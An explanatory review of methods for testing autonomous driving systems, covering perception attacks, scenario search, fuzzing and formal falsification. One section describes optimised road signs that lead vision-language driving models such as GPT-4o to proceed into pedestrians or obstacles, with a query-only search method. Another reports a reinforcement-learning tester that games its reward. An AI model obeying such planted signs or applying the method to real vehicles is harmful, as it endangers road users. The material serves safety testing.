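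When a test targets a specific condition, the time its effect must last depends on that condition. A fake stop sign only has to be detected briefly if the software stores detected signs. A hidden stop sign has to stay undetected for the car's whole approach. Testers should therefore find out whether a condition has to hold for a moment or for several seconds before they decide how precise the set-up has to be.

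### End-to-end agents in closed loop

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two end-to-end models, TransFuser and InterFuser, on a 1,130-metre route through busy traffic in CARLA. They disturbed only the camera images, not LiDAR or the other sensors. The disturbances imitated blur from sound waves that shake the camera's stabiliser, coloured strips from electromagnetic interference, and false objects added by a small digital change. Only the false-object attack used optimisation, with a substitute network, and none of the attacks aimed at a particular manoeuvre.

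The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every violation. Hitting another vehicle, for example, multiplies the score by 0.6. TransFuser scored 100 on clean images. With blur in every frame, it had 11 collisions, ran three red lights, completed 65% of the route and scored 0.13. With blur in every eleventh frame, about twice a second, it had two collisions and scored 36.

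The other results are much less orderly. With the weaker false objects, TransFuser scored 23.4 when they appeared in every frame, 1.1 when in every fourth frame, and 60 when in every eleventh. With coloured strips in every fourth frame, it scored 13 at low severity and 100 at medium and high severity. InterFuser scored only 74 on clean images because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, yet in three of its 18 disturbed runs it completed the route without a violation and scored 100.

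Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether a disturbance covers something important at a critical moment, but random variation could produce the same pattern. Each setting has a single score, from a simulator in which repeated runs of the same test often end differently, and one collision lowers the score from 100 to 60. The collapse under constant blur is too large to attribute to random variation, but the differences between the milder settings don't establish which disturbance is more dangerous.

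The comparison also does not show how much the optimisation contributed. The unoptimised blur did more damage than the optimised false objects when both appeared in every frame, but it was also far more visible. To measure the optimisation's effect, researchers would need to compare the false objects with random changes of the same size and repeat both many times.

### Signs that a language model can read

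Vision-language-action models can respond to the meaning of a sign as well as its appearance. Burbano and colleagues used DriveLM, a method that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera images and derives a driving action from the answers. In one scene, the car should have waited for pedestrians who were crossing. A sign reading "Proceed" did not change the decision, but the same word in slightly different colours did.

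To find such signs, the team first asked a language model to suggest short commands, telling it which earlier suggestions had worked. They kept up to ten commands, then used the cross-entropy method to search over wording and colours jointly. The method starts with a broad probability distribution over possible signs, tests a sample, and shifts the distribution towards the signs that worked best. It needs no gradient, so it also works on a commercial model that the searcher can only query.

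With GPT-4o answering the questions, the optimised signs produced the intended wrong action in 81.8% of tests on the images used in the search. On new images, the rate was 81.9%, compared with 2.1% without a sign. With InternVL, an open model, the rate on new images was 51.3%, but the model chose the intended wrong action 33.1% of the time even without a sign, so the sign had a much smaller effect than the success rate alone suggests.

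The 81.8% comes from open-loop tests in which a general-purpose model answered DriveLM's questions about recorded images. Burbano and colleagues did not test a model trained specifically for driving. They also put printed signs in front of a small robot car while another robot blocked its way. GPT-4o's output was to go ahead in 88% of cases when the sign was on the obstacle and 93% when it stood to the side, compared with 4% without a sign. One answer mentioned the risk of a collision but was still to go ahead because of the sign.

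The sign's wording and colours both affected the success rate. In tests where the sign was meant to make the car proceed, optimising only the colours gave a success rate of 58% with GPT-4o, optimising only the wording gave 66%, and optimising both gave 84%. The effect of colour is more relevant to sensitivity, because a person would read the same command whatever the colours. Testers checking how a car responds to a worker's sign therefore can't assume that a copy in slightly different colours will have the same effect.

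### Typing errors in text commands

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) changed only the written instructions given to two NVIDIA vision-language-action models, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They changed the capitalisation, scrambled letters within words and added typing errors, but kept the meaning intact. Speech recognition or faulty text processing could produce such errors without an attacker.

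The open-loop tests applied up to 100 random corruptions to each of 195 recorded scenes and counted a success if any of them increased the trajectory error by more than a metre. This happened in 33.6% of scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 11.5% for Alpamayo 1.5. Counting any success among up to 100 attempts is a simple kind of search, so these rates are far higher than the chance that a single typing error would do this.

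The successful searches took 18.6 attempts on average, which suggests that some scenes are easy to disturb while many others hardly react. If every scene were equally sensitive, a success rate of 33.6% within 100 attempts would mean that each corruption had about a 0.4% chance of working, and the successful searches would have taken about 47 attempts on average. A team choosing scenes for a targeted test could use this kind of measurement to avoid the easily disturbed ones, or to select them if it is looking for failures.

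In closed-loop tests, the team applied one random corruption each time the model ran instead of searching for one. Across 50 simulated clips, the attack succeeded in 72% for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5. An attack counted as successful if, for a sustained period, the car strayed further from the recorded path than in an uncorrupted run by more than a set amount. Most of these clips did not end in a crash, and Alpamayo 1 had only about three or four more collisions than without the corruption. A second uncorrupted run might also stray further than the first by chance, so the share of the 72% caused by typing errors depends on how often that happens.

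The corruption sometimes reduced the number of violations of one type. Teymoorianfard and colleagues explain that when a car is already heading for a failure, a deviation can mask that failure while moving it elsewhere or causing another. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with clean instructions, and some corrupted runs happened to keep it on the road. Testers who count only one type of failure may therefore mistake a changed failure for an improvement. The same caution applies to InterFuser's perfect scores under disturbance.

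The study also checked whether the models' written reasoning matched their driving. Under corrupted instructions, large changes in reasoning often came with little change in trajectory, and large changes in trajectory sometimes came with almost no change in reasoning. For Alpamayo 1, the corruptions changed the stated plan in up to 83% of scenes, and in those scenes the collision rate was slightly lower than with clean text. Written reasoning therefore does not reliably show testers the decisions that end-to-end designs hide. A phrase such as "turn into the alley" is weak evidence that a model has reached a target condition, and testers should confirm it from the trajectory.

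Clear malicious instructions had little effect on the trajectory, while scrambled harmless ones sometimes changed it a lot. GPT-4o's response to signs, by contrast, depended heavily on the meaning of the command. A simple program that corrected spelling and removed odd capitals and symbols made the typing-error attacks much less successful. It would do nothing against a well-spelled sign, so neither experiment can replace the other.

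### Patterns that occur without an attacker

An optimised input proves that a trigger exists, but not how often it would occur by chance. Optimised changes to thousands of individual pixels would practically never occur by chance. Inputs with a simple structure that many real objects share, such as stripes, matter more for ordinary roads.

Stereo cameras estimate distance by finding the same point in a left and a right image. The horizontal shift between the two positions, $d$, gives the distance $Z = fB/d$, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the distance between the cameras. As *DepthVanish* (2025) explains, a pattern that repeats every $s$ pixels matches almost equally well at $d$, $d + s$, $d - s$ and so on, which leaves several plausible distances.

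Suppose the cameras are 30 centimetres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A fence 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels between the two images. If its bars are 10 centimetres apart, the pattern repeats every 10 pixels, so shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match almost as well, and the fence could appear to be 15 or 7.5 metres away. A tiny difference in the image may determine which match is selected and so cause an error of several metres. A planner can jump in the same way between two paths with almost equal scores.

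The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests of how visual patterns affect several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, the perception software placed part of the vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, said such errors can also happen naturally, and the announcement gives striped fences as one example. It doesn't include error rates, so it is too early to say how often an ordinary fence would cause unnecessary braking. The team will present the full study in November 2026.

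Repetition alone is not always enough to make an attack work. In a test for *DepthVanish*, a patch with a simple repeating pattern placed 7 metres away appeared to be 7.1 metres away, probably because a small patch leaves plenty of other detail that the software can match. The researchers had to optimise the pattern's structure before the attack was effective. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) instead builds a patch from pattern elements without adjusting individual pixels, and its physical test placed such a patch next to an optimised one in front of a ground vehicle. Patterns that work without fine adjustment interest testers more, because a builder or sign-maker might produce something similar by accident.

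The other inputs vary in how closely they resemble ordinary driving. The typing errors in *ReasonBreak*'s closed-loop tests were random, so they are good evidence that sensitivity to text can matter without an attacker, though they may be more or less severe than real speech-recognition errors. Blur also occurs on real roads, but seldom in every frame and as severely as Sahu and colleagues simulated. An optimised command held up beside a crossing is unlikely to appear by accident. But road workers often hold signs, and the colour results suggest that a car might obey one sign and ignore another with the same words in a different colour.

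Testers can check whether an attack points to an ordinary corner case by replacing the optimised input with everyday objects that share its structure and measuring how often the effect remains. For the stripe experiments, they would drive towards real fences with different spacing, at different distances and in different light. The alley team may have to do this for its own equipment, since many roadblocks have stripes. If the stripes make the barrier look closer or further away than it is, the car may brake early or turn late, and the team would be testing the car's depth estimation as well as its decision to take the alley.

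## Search over traffic scenarios

Testers can also change the traffic, the road or the weather instead of the sensor data. For example, they can vary when a cyclist sets off, how sharply the road bends or how thick the fog is, and the simulator then generates the camera and LiDAR data. A cut-in, in which another driver moves into the lane just ahead, takes only three or four numbers to describe, compared with 39,600 for one DAVE-2 image. But each attempt takes far longer, because it requires simulating a whole drive. In *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), each cut-in took about 28 seconds in CARLA, so a search of two and a half hours tested only about 320.

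### One search on a cut-in

Most of these methods use evolutionary search, in which a program keeps a small population of scenarios, discards the harmless ones and builds new ones from the rest. The numbers in the following example are invented.

The first step is to encode each scenario as a list of values. Here there are three:

- the gap between the ego vehicle and the other car at the start of the run, from 20 to 60 metres
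- the speed difference, meaning how much slower the other car drives, from 2 to 12 metres per second
- the timing, meaning how long after the start the other car cuts in, from 0 to 5 seconds

The program then simulates each scenario and scores it. Time to collision is the gap $d$ divided by the closing speed $v$, or the number of seconds until impact if neither car changed speed. The fitness function is the smallest value during the run:

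$$F(x) = \min_k \frac{d_k}{v_k}$$

where $k$ counts the time steps after the cut-in begins at which the ego vehicle is still closing in. A collision scores zero, and the program caps the score at 10 seconds. In this example, the ego vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² as soon as the other car starts to move over. If the ego vehicle has already drawn level by then, the other car stays in its own lane and the run scores 10.

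| Starting gap (m) | Speed difference (m/s) | Timing (s) | Score (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 2 | 8.0 |
| 55 | 10 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 8 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

The program selects the two of these four random scenarios with the lowest scores, 4.0 and 3.5, and swaps their starting gaps to make two new scenarios. One has a gap of 40 metres, a speed difference of 4 and a timing of 4 seconds. It scores 6.0, so the program drops it. The other has a gap of 30 metres, a speed difference of 8 and a timing of 1 second, and scores 2.75, better than either parent.

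Mutation then changes one value at random. If the timing moves from 1 second to 2, the score falls to 1.75. The program keeps this scenario and repeats the cycle. Timings of 2.5 and 2.8 seconds bring the score down to 1.20 and 0.69, and at 3 seconds the cars collide. The program finds the right timing through small improvements, so it doesn't have to guess it in one go.

### Cliffs and plateaus

Now suppose the ego vehicle can also change lanes. Its planner brakes if the gap is at least 12 metres when the other car cuts in, and moves into an empty lane if the gap is between 6 and 12 metres. Below 6 metres there is no room to change lanes, so it brakes and hits the other car. In the next table, the starting gap is 30 metres, the speed difference is 8, and only the timing varies.

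| Timing (s) | Gap at the cut-in (m) | Score if it always brakes (s) | Score if it can change lane (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22.0 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 2.0 | 14.0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 2.2 | 12.4 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 2.5 | 10.0 | 1.20 | 10 |
| 2.8 | 7.6 | 0.69 | 10 |
| 3.2 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

The score jumps from about 1.5 to 10 just after 2.2 seconds (a cliff), then stays at 10 until 3 seconds (a plateau). Collisions begin after 3 seconds. The program discards all scenarios on the plateau because they look harmless, and settles at about 2.2 seconds.

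From there, a single mutation has to move the timing by at least 0.8 seconds to cross the plateau. If mutations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, this happens about once in 32,000 mutations. With a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, about 5% of mutations produce a collision, but the larger steps make fine adjustment harder. This score also steers the search away from the lane change itself, so it would not suit testers who want to see that.

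*Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025), which deals with ordinary software, calls a landscape of scores rugged if it has many local optima and neighbouring scores are poorly related, and neutral where a mutation changes the test but not the score. A learned driving system can produce both rugged and neutral landscapes.

A score can also improve steadily while the search gets no closer to a failure. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested TransFuser in CARLA with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action to take next. The program steered the car in front of TransFuser and could adjust a pedestrian and the weather. It received a small reward at every step for being close to TransFuser's car and a reward of one million for a collision.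 On a route with a left turn, the average distance between the cars fell as the program learned, but the program caused fewer collisions than random actions did. It had learned to steer so that its car dropped back towards TransFuser's, which earned the small rewards without causing a crash.

### Several scores at once

One number often can't describe a dangerous situation. A car that stops half a metre from a pedestrian has a small distance score, although it may have braked correctly. For an emergency-braking test, Sorokin and colleagues therefore used two scores, the distance to the pedestrian and the ego vehicle's speed.

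When scenarios have several scores, one scenario dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Suppose one scenario brings a pedestrian within 0.8 metres at 2 m/s, and another within 1.5 metres at 10 m/s. Neither dominates the other, so a multi-objective search can keep both and explore from each. A search on distance alone would drop the faster one. In the cut-in example, a second score, such as the ego vehicle's sideways movement, would also distinguish scenarios on the plateau from each other.

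Adding objectives can also waste search time. Giamattei and colleagues examined MORLOT, a method that uses reinforcement learning to search for violations of six requirements, including staying in lane and not hitting other vehicles. After finding violations of the easier requirements, MORLOT spent the rest of its four hours trying to make the car hit fixed objects such as traffic lights, because getting near them earned a high reward. It caused no such collisions in 60 runs.

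### Replacing some of the simulations

A surrogate model is a statistical model that predicts a scenario's score from its parameters, with much less computation than a simulation. The testers train it on scenarios they have already run, and simulate a new one only if the prediction is too uncertain. This lets them cover more scenarios with the same number of simulations when the score changes smoothly, but it is risky where the score changes abruptly. For example, a surrogate trained on timings of 1.0, 2.0 and 2.2 seconds would probably predict a score of about 1.2 seconds for a timing of 2.5 seconds, but the lane-changing car's actual score there is 10.

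SimFusion uses a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one, and predicts whether they would give the same test result rather than predicting the driving itself. If its classifier is confident enough that the results would match, SimFusion runs the scenario in the fast simulator. Otherwise, it uses the detailed one. Sorokin and colleagues trained the classifiers on 592 scenarios that they ran in both kinds of simulator.

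They tested two modular systems. Autoware Mini ran in CARLA and in a simple simulator that reports the true positions of obstacles. FrenetiX, a motion planner, ran in BeamNG and in CommonRoad, a two-dimensional simulator. All the methods used the same evolutionary search. The table gives the average number of failures over six runs, counting only failures that the detailed simulator confirmed.

| Test | Time per run | Fast simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
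|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini, pedestrian crossing | 3 hours | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Autoware Mini, cut-in | 2.5 hours | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| FrenetiX, motorway lane change | 6 hours | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On the cut-in, the surrogate found fewer failures than plain search in the detailed simulator, even though it evaluated more than twice as many scenarios. SimFusion found the most in all three tests. Sorokin and colleagues attribute this to the learned predictions, but in their own comparison, SimFusion's advantage over choosing the simulator at random was only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. If those runs were otherwise comparable, random choice would have found about 36 failures in FrenetiX, still more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from using a fast simulator alongside the detailed one.

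Collecting the paired runs needed for training took 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini. Spread over six searches, this raises the time per failure in the pedestrian test from 44 to 62 seconds. With only one search, the time per failure would be about 152 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds when searching in the detailed simulator alone.

SimFusion also misses some of the failures it comes across. The researchers reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, and 20% of the pedestrian tests and 16% of the FrenetiX tests failed in the detailed one. They write that the fast simulators erred mostly by missing failures, but the precision and recall they report imply that false alarms were more common. The difference matters to anyone copying the method, because false alarms waste time, whereas missed failures leave gaps in the results.

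### Fuzzing and the same crash again

Fuzzing, a technique from software security, feeds a program many altered inputs and keeps altering those that led to something interesting. In driving tests it overlaps heavily with evolutionary search. *AV-FUZZER*, published in 2020, describes a fuzzer that uses a genetic algorithm, as in the cut-in example, to change how other vehicles drive. It minimises the ego vehicle's safety potential, roughly the room it has left after allowing for braking. The fuzzer searches promising areas more closely and restarts from very different scenarios to avoid staying in one area. Its developers found five types of safety violation in Apollo, while other techniques found at most two.

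Scoring scenarios by the distance to other vehicles does not help a search find cases where a car runs a red light on an empty road. *DriveFuzz* (2022) presents a fuzzer that instead scores driving quality from the vehicle's physical state and checks each run against real traffic rules.

Even with restarts, a search can keep returning to one kind of crash. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at 100 consecutive runs of AV-Fuzzer and found that most of the collisions were of the same type. The search uses the first few near-misses it finds as parents for the next generation, and their offspring resemble them.

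One remedy is to reward scenarios for being different. BehAVExplor (2023) clusters the ego vehicle's behaviour over time, so the search can favour a scenario in which the car does something new even if it comes no closer to a crash. DeepHyperion (2021) divides the possible tests into a grid by features that a person can understand, such as how sharply a road bends. It keeps the test closest to failure in each cell, so tests with mild bends are compared only with each other. In the cut-in example, either approach could retain a scenario on the plateau because changing lane is new behaviour, and a later mutation could start from that scenario.

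### From conflicts to collisions

Chen and colleagues instead search first for conflicts, in which two vehicles reach the same place within three seconds of each other. Conflicts are much more common than near-collisions, so the search has more varied situations to build on.

Each scenario lists the speed and manoeuvre of every other vehicle, second by second. In the first stage, a genetic algorithm maximises the number of conflicts with the ego vehicle. If another car would reach a shared spot more than three but no more than 15 seconds before or after the ego vehicle, the program changes that car's speed by 1 m/s all the way there, to bring the arrival times closer together. After five rounds, the scenario with the most conflicts goes into a second stage, which makes smaller, more local changes to turn conflicts into collisions. Its score is

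$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(3 - \Delta t_i) + (3 - \Delta t_{\min})$$

where $N$ is the number of conflicts, $\Delta t_i$ is the difference in arrival times for conflict $i$ in seconds, and $\Delta t_{\min}$ is the smallest of these. Two conflicts with differences of 0.5 and 2 seconds score $1.75 + 2.5 = 4.25$. The average keeps pressure on every conflict, while the last term favours the one closest to a crash.

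The team tested Apollo 7.0 on a straight road with two other vehicles. They ran each method three times, with 1,600 simulations per run. On average, the two-stage search found 310 collisions of 11 types, AV-Fuzzer found 302 of five types, and MOSAT, a search that mutates whole driving patterns, found 266 of nine types. On the full map, the two-stage search found 178 collisions of 13 types, and Legend, which starts from real accident reports, found 110 of 11 types.

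The two-stage search doubled the diversity found by AV-Fuzzer only, although the abstract describes a doubling over existing methods. Its lead over MOSAT is small. It found 9, 12 and 11 types of collision in its three runs, and MOSAT's best run found 10, so chance could account for part of the difference. Chen and colleagues' tests of variants of their search are better evidence that the first stage helps. Without that stage, the search found 197 collisions of seven types. When they also replaced the targeted changes with random ones, it found 123 collisions of four types.

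### Pairs on either side of the boundary

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, which searches for pairs of similar tests where the system passes one and fails the other. These pairs show how close a failure is to safe driving, which a list of crashes doesn't. Riccio and Tonella used DeepJanus on lane-keeping networks with the DAVE-2 design in the BeamNG simulator, and varied the shape of the road.

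For each road $m$, the program calculates a margin $e(m)$, the smallest distance by which the car's centre stayed inside its lane. The margin is negative if the car left the lane. For a pair of roads, the search minimises

$$f_2 = \begin{cases} e(m_1)\,e(m_2) & \text{if this is positive} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the car stays in its lane on both roads, with margins of 0.8 and 0.3 metres, the pair scores 0.24. With margins of 0.2 and −0.1 metres, the pair straddles the boundary and gets the best possible score, −1. A second fitness function rewards pairs whose roads are similar to each other but different from those in pairs already found, so that the search spreads along the whole boundary.

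Riccio and Tonella ran DeepJanus ten times on each of two networks. One had trained on a single wavy road, and the other on that road plus 30 more varied ones. The better-trained network's boundary consisted almost entirely of roads that broke American design guidelines, while the other's included many valid roads. Both networks have a boundary, so finding failures alone would not have distinguished them as clearly.

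Boundary pairs also help testers judge how precisely they must set up a scene. In the cut-in example, a timing of 2.9 seconds leads to a lane change and 3.1 seconds to a collision. Another pair, at 3.7 and 3.8 seconds, marks the point where the ego vehicle draws level and the cut-in no longer happens, so the collision window is about 0.75 seconds wide. Because outcomes can vary between identical runs, testers would have to repeat each pair before relying on these boundaries. Boundary search also still has the plateau problem. If two scenarios both score 10, moving either along the plateau leaves the product unchanged, and the search depends on the reward for variety to get across.

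### Following gradients through traffic

All these searches need only a score for each run. With a suitable simulator, a search can instead calculate how each steering or braking command of another driver affects the score. Let $a$ be one such command, $s_k$ the state of the other road users at step $k$ and $q_k$ the state of the ego vehicle. Then

$$\frac{dF}{da} = \sum_k \left( \frac{\partial F}{\partial s_k}\frac{ds_k}{da} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial q_k}\frac{dq_k}{da} \right)$$

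The term with $s_k$ is the direct effect of the other car ending up somewhere else. Calculating it requires only a differentiable formula for how a car moves. The term with $q_k$ is the effect of the ego vehicle's reaction. Calculating it requires gradients through the sensor simulation, the networks, the planner and the physics, which most driving simulators can't provide.

KING (2022) takes gradients through a simple model of vehicle motion instead of CARLA's physics. A search can also leave the driving system's reaction out of the gradient and rerun the system after each update, so that the next score reflects its real reaction. AdvSim (2021) treats the driving system as a black box and needs no gradients from it. It changes the paths of vehicles in recorded traffic and updates the LiDAR data to match. This makes it suitable for testing a complete LiDAR-based stack, including how the stack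 handles objects hidden behind a vehicle that the search has moved.

A gradient makes each step more efficient when there are many commands to adjust, but it only describes how the score changes near the current commands. In the cut-in example, the gradient at a timing of 2 seconds is −1, so delaying the cut-in by 0.1 seconds lowers the score by 0.1. On the plateau, the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate that there is a cliff.

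### Comparisons with random search

An elaborate search is worthwhile only if it outperforms random testing with the same number of runs, which can be surprisingly hard. In the version of the cut-in where the ego vehicle always brakes, about 8% of scenarios drawn at random from the three ranges end in a collision. Thirty random runs would have a 93% chance of finding at least one, so a paper could report many crashes in this test even if its search contributed little.

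MORLOT's reported advantage over random search depended on how the study detected collisions. Haq and colleagues, who developed MORLOT, reported the advantage in 2023 after testing both methods on TransFuser. Giamattei and colleagues repeated the comparison on three routes, with 20 four-hour runs for each method and route. They found that an option in the code, at its default setting, stopped random search from using the simulator's collision and lane sensors. A collision found by random search therefore counted only if the measured distance between the objects reached zero, which often didn't happen even when they touched, whereas any violation registered by a sensor counted for MORLOT.

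With this handicap, random search averaged 8 violations across the three routes, compared with 28 for MORLOT. With the sensors on, it averaged 27, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The team then tried a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, with the single goal of causing a collision with the vehicle in front. It caused about twice as many collisions as random search on two routes, but fewer on the route with the left turn. Learning can therefore help, but testing on only one favourable route would have been misleading.

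Neither Sorokin and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues included pure random search in their 2026 comparisons, so their results support a ranking of the methods they tested but don't show how much any of them improves on random search. Chen and colleagues' variant with random changes is close to random search, but it still uses a score to decide which scenarios to keep.

Comparisons across papers are even less reliable, since researchers use different simulators, starting scenarios and definitions of a violation. AV-Fuzzer, BehAVExplor and Chen and colleagues' experiments all depend on LGSVL, a simulator that its developers no longer maintain. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) offers a common basis for comparing methods in CARLA. It describes every scenario in the same low-level terms, such as the points a vehicle passes through and the time it sets off. It connects five testing methods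 to 12 driving systems, which include modular stacks, end-to-end models and systems based on vision-language models.

So far, Cheng and colleagues have published only examples of what Drivora can find, without failure counts or comparisons between methods, and they leave systematic experiments to future work. In one example, a vision-language system stood still for a long time because it mistook a speed-limit sign for a stop sign. In another, three cars running the same software blocked each other, which no test with a single ego vehicle could reveal. Drivora can run many simulations in parallel, and the number completed grows almost in proportion to the number running at once, although CARLA's results may be less repeatable on a heavily loaded computer.

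### Failures counted and faults found

A search can find far more failures than the software has faults. In SimFusion's pedestrian test, three parameters described the whole scenario and 60% of the runs failed, so the 247 failures can't all come from separate faults. Sorokin and colleagues sorted the failures into groups with similar features. SimFusion's failures covered 94% of the groups, compared with 60% for the detailed simulator alone, but they were spread much less evenly, with most of them in a few groups.

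The deep Q-network's extra collisions have the same weakness, since many of them repeat one kind of crash. On the two routes where it did well, the network had learned to drive the other car into roadside obstacles, which left the car's tail in TransFuser's lane.

The total number of failures can hide what kinds a search found. For *Bug2Scenario* (2026), researchers ran DriveFuzz 1,000 times, and 169 runs triggered at least one failure check. Of these, 150 involved a red light and only 23 a collision, with some runs counted in more than one category. When the researchers checked the 169 runs by hand, they disagreed with DriveFuzz's labels in 13 cases and were unsure about 19.

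Counting types of failure is better, but the result depends on how the types are defined. *Dynasto* (2026) removes near-duplicates with a similarity threshold, which its developers set using about 100 hand-sorted scenarios. Because two cut-ins with slightly different sideways positions may look distinct in the raw data, they group the remaining scenarios by more meaningful features. *Dance of the ADS* (2024) clustered its collisions and then sorted them by hand into 54 types, but a coarser scheme might have given 20. Chen and colleagues' 11 types and AV-Fuzzer's original five also come from separate classifications, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

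Even a perfect list of crash types would not identify the underlying faults. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a car may hit the vehicle ahead because perception missed it or because the control module never sent the signal to brake. The crashes look the same from outside but need different repairs. Conversely, one error in predicting other drivers' movements could cause a rear-end collision in one scenario and a side collision in another.

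Engineers can better estimate the number of faults by repairing one suspected cause and rerunning every recorded failure several times. The failures that disappear probably shared that cause. This works best for modular stacks, where a repair may change only a few lines of code. Engineers usually repair an end-to-end model by retraining it, which can change its response to every scenario, so two failures that disappear together may have had different causes.

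## Reaching one named condition rather than any failure

A search for collisions can reward any scenario that brings two vehicles closer together. This doesn't help testers who want to get the car into the alley, because the search also rewards near misses on the wide road, which get them no closer to that goal. They need a score that improves as a test gets closer to their target condition.

### Turning a condition into a distance

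For ordinary code, software testers have a standard way to build such a score, called branch distance, which measures how far a test's values were from satisfying a condition. Suppose a program contains the instruction "if x > 10, do A", and the testers want A to run. Tests with x = 2 and x = 7 both fail, so the testers can't tell from the result alone which was better. For a failing test, the branch distance is 10 − x plus a small constant, so that x = 10, which also fails, does not score zero. The distance is about 3 for x = 7 and about 8 for x = 2, so a search that minimises it will select 7 and move on towards 11.

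If a condition has two parts, the search uses the sum of their distances if they are joined by "and", or the smaller distance if they are joined by "or". When the instruction is nested inside other conditions, the search also counts how many of those the test has yet to satisfy.

A planner that compares the costs of two routes branches on which cost is lower. If the alley costs 4.8 and the wide road 4.5, the distance to the condition "the alley has the lower cost" is about 0.3.

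### Conditions that unfold over time

Other conditions concern timing, such as "the car brakes within one second of a pedestrian entering the lane". Temporal logic is a formal language for such conditions, with operators such as "always" and "eventually, within one second". A formula's robustness value is positive if a run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it, and the size of the value measures the margin.

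The value for "x > c" is x − c. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest value within its time window.

For the pedestrian, let $p(t)$ be how many metres the person is inside the lane, with negative values outside it, and let $b(t)$ be the car's deceleration in m/s². A simple version of the rule requires that whenever the pedestrian is in the lane, the car brakes at more than 3 m/s² at some point in the next second. Its robustness value is

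$$\rho = \min_t \; \max\Big( -p(t),\; \max_{t \le t' \le t+1} b(t') - 3 \Big)$$

If the pedestrian never comes closer than 1.5 metres to the lane and the car never brakes, $\rho$ is 1.5. The run satisfies the rule, but only because nothing happened. If the pedestrian walks a metre into the lane while the car brakes at a steady 2.5 m/s², $\rho$ is −0.5 and the run violates the rule. (A full version would also exempt a car that has already stopped.)

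Falsification is the search for violations of a formal requirement. Tools such as S-TaLiRo and Breach do this by minimising the robustness value. In this example, the search would first bring the pedestrian closer to the lane and then look for weak braking. To reach a target condition instead, testers write the condition as a formula and maximise its robustness.

However, the number mixes units. The 1.5 was in metres and the −0.5 in m/s², but the search compares them directly. Testers therefore have to choose a scale for each quantity, and a poor choice can make the search concentrate on the wrong one.

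### Conditions inside a network

Branch distance can be computed only for a condition that is written in the code. A perception network has no line that reads "if the cyclist looks like a sign". It runs the same multiplications and additions for every image, and the mistake is in the resulting numbers. If conventional code later checks whether the label is "cyclist", the result is only yes or no, which again doesn't show whether one input is closer than another to triggering the condition.

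Some detectors output a score for every label, and testers can build a distance from those. Suppose the simulator has placed a cyclist in view, and the detector scores that object 0.7 for "cyclist" and 0.2 for "sign". The gap of 0.5 looks like a natural distance, but it can mislead. Thick fog might lower the scores to 0.1 and 0.05. The gap is then tiny, although the detector has simply lost the cyclist. If the software ignores scores below 0.5, a better distance also requires a confident "sign":

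$$d = \max(0,\, s_{\text{cyclist}} - s_{\text{sign}}) + \max(0,\, 0.5 - s_{\text{sign}})$$

The original image scores 0.8 and the foggy one 0.5. A dusk image with scores of 0.55 and 0.35 gets the lower score, 0.35, so the search would continue from the dusk image rather than the foggy one.

An end-to-end model may not produce label scores. Testers can still write a temporal-logic formula about the trajectory, such as "the car enters the alley within ten seconds", and score how close each run comes to satisfying it. This works for any driving system, but the score may barely change until the model switches routes, so the search has little to guide it before then.

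### Interactions between features

Branch distance remains useful where readable code connects the parts of a car. Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, looked for failures that arise when independent functions affect each other, even though each may work perfectly by itself. For example, cruise control might command more speed while emergency braking commands a full stop, and a rule has to determine which command reaches the wheels.

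Their search uses separate distance functions for each interaction, which combine ordinary code-coverage measures with measures of how close two features are to a harmful interaction. On two versions of an industrial self-driving system, it found more than twice as many interaction failures with the combined distances as with distances based on coverage alone or on failure alone. This is good evidence that a score tailored to the target helps. But the result is a count of failures found, and does not give the chance of reaching a particular interaction that an engineer names. Engineers also need to know that chance when they check a repair. Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020) set out to automate such repairs in *Automated repair of feature interaction failures in automated driving systems*.

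### Calculating a hard situation in advance

For simple traffic situations, testers can calculate a suitable test from the physics instead of searching for it. In *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018) point out that the requirement "do not crash" is trivially easy to falsify. If a very slow car cuts in just ahead of a fast one, a crash is unavoidable, and testers learn nothing about the software. They wanted starting states from which staying safe is hard but possible.

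To find them, they compute a controlled invariant set $S$. From every state $x$ in this set, some control input $u$ keeps the car in the set whatever disturbance $d$ occurs:

$$\forall x \in S \;\; \exists u \;\; \forall d : \; F(x, u, d) \in S$$

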